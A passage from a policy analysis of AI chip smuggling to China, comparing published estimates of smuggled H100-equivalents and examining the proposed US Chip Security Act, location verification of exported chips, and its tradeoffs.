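The range around that figure runs from fewer than 8,000 chips (38 dealers selling 204 each) to 1.8 million (150 dealers selling 12,000 each). Dealers may also exaggerate to journalists, or several shops may advertise the same stock.

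For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to 20 to 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when Nvidia could not ship the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, with one dealer, Gate of the Era, handling almost $400 million. For both years combined, the dealer count gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

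### Combining the two counts

Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two approaches, giving more weight to the case count because indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the other approach's median of 700,000 than to the case count's 530,000, because both sets of results include a few very high values that pull the averages up.

Averaging also makes the interval narrower. The low end of the combined estimate is 290,000, higher than for either approach alone. The narrower interval is justified only if the two approaches have different errors, but they share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases are used in both. Epoch AI also can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

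Epoch AI overstates its case when it calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. Its own model gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and the chance is higher if you rely only on the case count.

### Three estimates with shared sources

Two other public estimates look reassuringly similar.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
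| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Grunewald and Fist wrote their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the CNAS summary, their simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers abroad. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy in bulk from server makers or chip makers and send on part of the hardware. In 2023, they had forecast a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later estimate is 11 times that number.

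They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although they call this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds its own simulation for 2025, which has a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median was 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment became public, so that one case raised it by 30%.

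The ChinaTalk total counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100-equivalent, but Epoch AI calculates that the estimate included many weaker A100s and was equivalent to only about 103,000 H100s. Correcting this would lower the total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk also calculated its interval by adding the two years' low ends together and then their high ends, which makes the interval too wide unless an unusually low year for smuggling always goes with another low year.

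Epoch AI took its figures for dealers and their sales largely from the CNAS work, and all three estimates rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If the dealers in those articles overstated their business, all three estimates are too high, so their agreement adds little confidence. Epoch AI's case count is the most independent part because much of it rests on indictments, but ChinaTalk had also adjusted its estimate for the largest of those indictments.

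### The Malaysian customs gap

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on dealers or informants. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

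Smuggling could easily produce this pattern. An importer has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since China doesn't ban them, but an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide them from Malaysian authorities. At the average price and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, a plausible share for one route.

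There are other possible explanations:

- **Where the servers were made.** Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are being sent. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wiwynn and Supermicro both have plants in Johor, and that Supermicro's can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a company ships ordinary servers from Johor to a buyer in Singapore who sells them to China, China may record an import from Malaysia that Malaysia recorded as an export to Singapore.
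- **Broad customs codes.** Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that the codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, so the two countries may also classify the same machine differently.
- **Goods in transit.** Servers that only pass through a Malaysian free trade zone may not appear in the country's ordinary export figures.

Freight and insurance also make import values slightly higher than export values, but they can't explain a sixfold difference.

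Where companies build factories can affect trade figures. For example, China's imports of chip-making machines from Southeast Asia have risen, and an analyst in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* attributes this mainly to American manufacturers expanding in Southeast Asia.

Smugglers do use the transit route, though. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers, declared as electric components, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. If such a shipment got through and the buyer declared it correctly in China, it would add to the gap.

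The price per machine would help to distinguish between these explanations. A server with eight restricted GPUs costs around $300,000, many times more than an ordinary one. If most of the $3.8 billion consists of machines at that price, ordinary servers from Johor can't account for it. Without prices per machine, the gap is a good reason to look closely at Malaysia, but only weak evidence of how many chips are involved.

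### Small beside the world, large beside China

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity but about a third of China's. The world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations equal a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China has about 1.2 million from those sources.

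| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of world capacity | Share of capacity inside China |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5% | 19% |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 8% | 57% |

A chip maker could lose track of 3% of its chips without its sales figures looking unusual. Those chips could increase the computing capacity that Chinese developers have inside China by half. Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100-equivalents to all the computing capacity that the American AI company xAI had at the time.

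Percentages from different sources are often not comparable because some sources count rented capacity as China's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which they rent about a million abroad. It estimates that smuggled chips make up 16% of that total, or 25% of the capacity inside China. Grunewald also includes rented capacity in the total when estimating that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

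ChinaTalk separately arrived at about 2.8 million too, by working out how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. Its estimate assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at a given moment. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so the close match is partly luck.

Smuggled chips may also be more useful than their share suggests. Huawei has become the largest source of computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that this measure may not reflect real performance. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. However, smuggled chips spread among hundreds of small buyers can't be combined to train a frontier model, and Nvidia won't service them.

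### Estimates for 2026

No estimate for 2026 is as detailed as Epoch AI's for the period through 2025. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4% of the chips that American companies planned to produce in 2026, which would be 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). If they were all B200s, they would equal about 630,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median for the whole period through 2025.

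For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new US policy by early November. He wrote before Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter, so his figure may be low.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has the highest estimate. It believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, excluding chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides this figure by the rated power of each GPU to get 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. That is 2.1 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

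This conversion may be far too high. SemiAnalysis didn't explain what the 1.5 gigawatts covers, and a data centre also needs power for processors, networking and cooling. On the assumptions used earlier for the Portuguese order, each B200 accounts for about 2.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 660,000 of them, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 10 kilowatts a server, it would run about 920,000 H200s. Both estimates are in the upper half of Epoch AI's range, and SemiAnalysis may be including chips that arrived in 2026.

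The cases made public this autumn are much smaller. In October US prosecutors charged a computer supplier's owner with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, or about 10,000 chips at the Supermicro price. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China. These smaller cases don't yet show that smuggling has fallen. Prosecutors made the Supermicro allegations public ten months after the shipments they describe, so cases about 2026 shipments may not appear until well into 2027.

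## Whether the law should require chips to be trackable

Estimates of chip smuggling vary so much partly because US law rarely requires anyone to find out where a chip is after its first delivery. The Chip Security Act would require some form of later check on AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### How the bill has changed

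Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the bill in the House, and Republican Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, using techniques feasible at the time. It would also have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with.

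The sponsors soon loosened these terms. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. By the end of August, another draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had extended the 180 days to a year. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer version to be added to the House's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

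| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | Any approved method that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
| Study of further safeguards | Includes workload checks and ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Names neither |
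| Safeguards that the study supports | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

Negotiators had not released the final wording by early December, and it may differ from the June text. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, that the bill had changed little.

Under the June text, Commerce could accept three kinds of check: a periodic audit or inventory at the data centre, a timed exchange with a landmark server, or a statement from an organisation that it can account for all its chips. The statement must come from a company based in the United States or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. A US company must also certify that it has kept continuous control of the chips.

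If Commerce chose to accept audits, a data centre could comply with the bill without any electronic check, but some supporters describe a stricter bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised it as meaning that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged". In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco describes chips equipped with location-verification mechanisms.

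The requirement would cover 3A090 chips, and servers containing them, that their makers design or market for data centres. It would leave out ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It would apply only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so an H100 that has been in Johor since 2024 would probably come under it only when its owner sold or moved it. Many of the roughly 3.6 million AI chips that were outside the United States and China by late 2025 could therefore go unchecked for years. Commerce would gain a separate power to verify the location of chips already exported, but it would not have to use it.

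### The route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Supermicro indictment had become public a week earlier. In July, according to *Tech* (2026) from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Senate negotiators added the bill to a package of amendments to their defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China.

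The defence bill then stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final package. Eastland reports that his approval was the last they needed before a vote.

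The Chip Security Act will probably become law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate appeared on the day of Scott's approval and may not account for it. The defence bill could still change late, as it did in 2025, when Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act.

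The AI Overwatch Act would change who may have advanced chips, but not how anyone checks where the chips are. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also let Congress block export licences for advanced chips. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, compares this power to Congress's oversight of arms sales. Other provisions target Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which the November 2026 rule already restricts.

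### Four powers over a chip

People arguing about "tracking" often confuse finding a chip with controlling it. The table shows what each of four powers would mean for a server in Johor.

| Power | What would happen | Position in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | The chip answers a landmark, and somebody records the result | Commerce may require it, or accept an audit or a company's statement instead |
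| Limiting use by location (geofencing) | The chip stops or slows down unless it can show that it is in an approved place | Commerce has no duty to require it |
| Remote disabling (a kill switch) | Somebody sends a command that turns the chip off | Commerce has no duty to require it |
| Monitoring workloads | Somebody learns whether a tenant is, for example, training a large model | Not mentioned |

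The bill therefore requires verification that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. Reporting the chip's location is one way to provide that verification, but not the only way. The bill doesn't require any of the other three powers.

They also fail in different ways. If a network cable breaks in Johor, a location check goes unanswered and someone may have to make a phone call. With geofencing, the same broken cable could shut down a hospital's computers. Anyone who stole the secret command for a kill switch might be able to shut down data centres in many countries at once. Monitoring workloads wouldn't stop anything from running, but it could expose a customer's trade secrets.

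The June text gives less protection against kill switches than it appears to. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them. The text also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers and allows the later study of safeguards to cover "any other method" Commerce thinks appropriate. A plain prohibition would reassure foreign buyers more, and supporters who only want location checks would lose nothing.

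### The case for a legal duty

Tracking tools that chip makers run on their own tend to miss the buyers most likely to divert chips. Nvidia's new requirement to use Fleet Intelligence covers only neoclouds outside the United States, and a front company that plans to resell its servers unopened has no reason to install it. A law would also apply to distributors, resellers and other chip designers such as AMD, so careful sellers would be less likely to lose orders to lax ones.

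A tracking law would give someone in the supply chain a duty to check the chips, even though smugglers would ignore it as they ignore the existing law. A failure to confirm the chips' location would give investigators a lead. Today a seller can often avoid liability by knowing nothing about what happened after a resale, but a seller that received a failed location check could no longer say that nothing had looked wrong.

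BIS has too few inspectors to check in person where chips are. It has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and Transformer calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained". Electronic checks would let that officer go to the sites where chips had stopped responding.

The cost is also small. Landmark servers would cost a few dollars per chip a year, while the chip itself costs tens of thousands. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, about the release price of 350 H100s. That figure excludes companies' spending, which could be much higher if Commerce relied on audits.

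Supporters also make an argument that should appeal to chip makers. Chairman Brian Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence about where chips go if it is to export them. In line with this, the bill would have Commerce assess whether it could relax export rules for chips that have a security mechanism.

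Honest buyers could gain a lot if accepting location checks got them licences faster. Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,048 B200s and waits an extra month for a licence. If it could have rented out each chip for $3 an hour, it loses 2,048 × 720 hours × $3, or about $4.4 million. A year of location checks at $3.50 a chip would cost about $7,000. However, the bill only calls for recommendations, so buyers might get the checks without the faster licences.

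All of these benefits depend on the US government wanting to keep the chips from China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that this might soon change. The administration began to allow H200 sales in January 2026, which supported his view for a while. The November rule and the AI Overwatch Act now suggest otherwise, but a tracking law would outlast several more changes of policy and be much less useful under some of them.

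### Built-in controls as security flaws

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement denying that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and saying that they never should. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia argued that nobody can build one that only the right people can use, so a deliberate backdoor is a vulnerability that hackers haven't found yet. It cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read protected communications. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia rejected comparisons with the software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software and controls it.

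This is a good argument against kill switches but a much weaker one against location checks. As Transformer points out, timed location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The landmark receives no information about the data the chip is processing, and the customer can know exactly when the exchange happens.

Some risk remains. A data centre that blocks outside traffic would have to let some in, and faulty firmware could introduce a new weakness. The buyer must also trust the chip maker not to add other functions in a later firmware update. Anyone who installs Nvidia's updates already trusts Nvidia in this way, but a tracking law gives foreign governments a reason to think about it.

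Nvidia has since moved some way towards the bill. Fleet Intelligence fits the distinction the company drew in 2025, since customers install the software themselves and can read the agent's code. But a neocloud that must use it to stay on good terms with Nvidia doesn't have the free choice that a phone's owner has.

### Whether the technique is ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined others in asking Congress to first conduct a full review of feasibility and standards. They feared that the requirements would cost too much and not achieve their aims.

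Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Still, the H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence make it hard to believe that the basic technique is infeasible.

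The trade group has a better case for the word "untested". Nobody has publicly shown that timed checks work across hundreds of thousands of GPUs, with real firewalls and owners who want to cheat. A year is probably enough to start with new chips in large, well-connected data centres, but it may be too short to include every small reseller and older model.

The sponsors have already answered some of the industry's complaints. A new chip design takes two or three years, so a 180-day deadline would have been unworkable if the bill had required new hardware. The later text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks, and it includes a seven-month study of methods and costs before any requirement. It also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

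This flexibility could also let Commerce choose a check that barely works. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or very short-notice ones. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the practical point is sound. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly had time to set out replicas before two inspections. Commerce could fix this in its rule without changing the bill.

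Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, since Commerce would have up to two years to study them and up to two more to require them. At the current pace of AI progress, a safeguard that arrives in late 2030 may be too late to matter for the systems that worry the bill's supporters.

### The burden on honest buyers

Nearly all buyers are honest, and they would do most of the work of complying. Audits would cost small buyers much more per chip. If an auditor charges $30,000 a visit, one visit a year would cost an operator with 20,000 H100s about 0.004% of the chips' release price, and a university with 64 of them about 1.4%. Electronic checks suit small buyers better, because the cost of these checks rises with the number of chips.

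The choice of methods also favours American companies. A US cloud company with a data centre in Johor could certify that it controls its own chips and can account for them. A Malaysian operator there could do the same only if Commerce decided it was reliable. The difference is partly justified because US courts can reach the American company more easily. But foreign operators still have a fair complaint, which Commerce could reduce by publishing what they have to do to qualify.

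Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require much more of a new neocloud in a country with a history of diversion than of a hospital in Denmark, which might face few requirements. Smugglers could then move to wherever the checks were lightest, as they have done with licensing rules, so Commerce would need some random checks everywhere.

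### Lost sales and Huawei

Jensen Huang's main objection to export controls is that they give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times considers this the strongest argument that critics of chip sales still have to answer. It applies mostly to sales bans, such as the one in the AI Overwatch Act, and less to the Chip Security Act, which doesn't stop Nvidia from selling to anyone who may lawfully buy.

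Tracking could also reduce sales if buyers outside China came to see American chips as instruments of surveillance and bought Chinese ones instead. In 2025 Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind American companies in quality and scale. Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also risk breaking US export rules. Switching from Nvidia to AMD wouldn't avoid tracking, because both would have to comply, so for now customers who dislike it have few good alternatives.

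That could change if Huawei catches up. The June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and lets it waive the requirements, but only if the mechanisms both place an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and Commerce's other export powers have failed to deal with the foreign chips. Commerce must also send Congress a detailed quantitative case 30 days before a waiver.

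Nobody has published good evidence of how many sales chip makers would lose because of tracking. Fleet Intelligence may soon provide some. If foreign neoclouds accept it and keep ordering chips, the fear that tracking would drive many customers away will look exaggerated, although they might react differently to a system that a foreign government controls.

### China's objections

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip and asked it for documents. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20.

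Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much it feared the H20 and how much it wanted an excuse. But it could cite the bill's original text from that May, which called for the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Those changes could include disabling the chips. A later version dropped that phrase, removing one of China's better arguments.

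Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

The requirement would work poorly for licensed sales to China. An H200 exported lawfully to Shenzhen would also need a security mechanism. A location check could confirm that the chip was still in China, but not whether it had moved from an internet company to a military laboratory in the same city, which is the diversion a licence is meant to prevent. China could also forbid local data centres from responding to foreign landmark servers, and every licensed chip there would then fail its check. The commercial loss might be small, since Nvidia has already stopped its licensed shipments.

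### Buyers in other countries

Governments outside the United States have mixed interests. Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia for its buyers' names after the Gigabyte rack appeared in Shanghai loan papers, so at least one government wants more information about chips on its territory. It may be less happy if only Washington gets that information. The European objections described in Mint concern the restrictions on chip-making equipment, not location checks.

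Some countries restrict the transfer of data abroad. The bill would require Commerce to explain how its rule applies in countries with such laws and to be flexible where necessary. A local organisation could run the landmark and send Commerce only the result. Countries that want to build their own AI industries might also ask for a written promise that nobody can use the system to turn their chips off.

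### Who holds the data and what follows a missed check

The June text allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. It would work much like a chip registry, with the same benefits for inspectors and the same risk of leaks.

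Each option for who holds the tracking data has a drawback. Chip makers have a conflict of interest because they profit from further sales, and foreign buyers may distrust the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An independent body could be more widely trusted, but someone would have to set it up and fund it. The existing confidentiality rules for export records would apply, but they mostly protect companies against public disclosure and wouldn't stop hackers from stealing the data from an agency.

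To limit the damage from a leak, a landmark operator could keep the raw response times and send BIS only the serial number, the date and whether the response times showed that the chip was outside the forbidden countries. BIS could ask for the raw times if a chip failed the check. The customer should be able to see its own results and correct mistakes, and the host country could receive the results for chips in its territory.

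The original text required a company to report credible information about diversion. The later text would let Commerce ask for a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. That would catch more smuggling, since diverted chips usually stop responding and leave no other evidence, but it would also produce far more false alarms.

A short delay would remove most false alarms. If 3,600 chips miss a check by chance on a given day and owners fix half of the remaining faults each day, only about 28 will still not be responding a week later. BIS could then ask for an explanation and perhaps a video check, and send someone if the answer was poor or many chips from one site had stopped responding together. It could hold back new shipments while it waited. A missed check alone shouldn't lead to a fine, because the chip may be broken.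 Failing to report the problem, or lying about the cause, is a better reason for a penalty.

### Checking an international agreement

Some researchers want to use similar tools to verify an international agreement on AI, such as one that limits the training of very powerful models. Rehman argues that Commerce's location records under the bill could later help verify a treaty. Verification would require knowing where the large stocks of chips are, and a registry with regular checks would be a start.

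The Chip Security Act would supply only a small part of it. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, where about 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 is. About another 10% is in China, much of it on Chinese chips that the bill doesn't cover. An agreement between the two countries would have to cover the chips in both.

It would also need to find out what the chips are doing. Export rules mostly concern whether a chip is in a forbidden place or serving a forbidden user, but a limit on training also applies to chips that are where they should be. Yonadav Shavit proposed one approach in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to check that it matched those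 records. The current bill does not include the power to monitor workloads in this way, which is the power companies would probably resist most.

Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. China would not accept response times from landmarks that Nvidia runs for the US government, and the United States would not accept Huawei's word about its own chips. The two countries would need to examine the hardware and software jointly, or give the work to a body that both could inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. Relying on inspections makes an early agreement more practical, but both countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret data centres.

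Epoch AI's median estimate is that China holds 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, and their owners have good reason not to declare them. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would have to find and declare these chips itself, perhaps in return for a promise not to punish the buyers. Both governments would also have to count new chips as they left the factories, because a secret stock could otherwise keep growing while every declared chip passed its checks.
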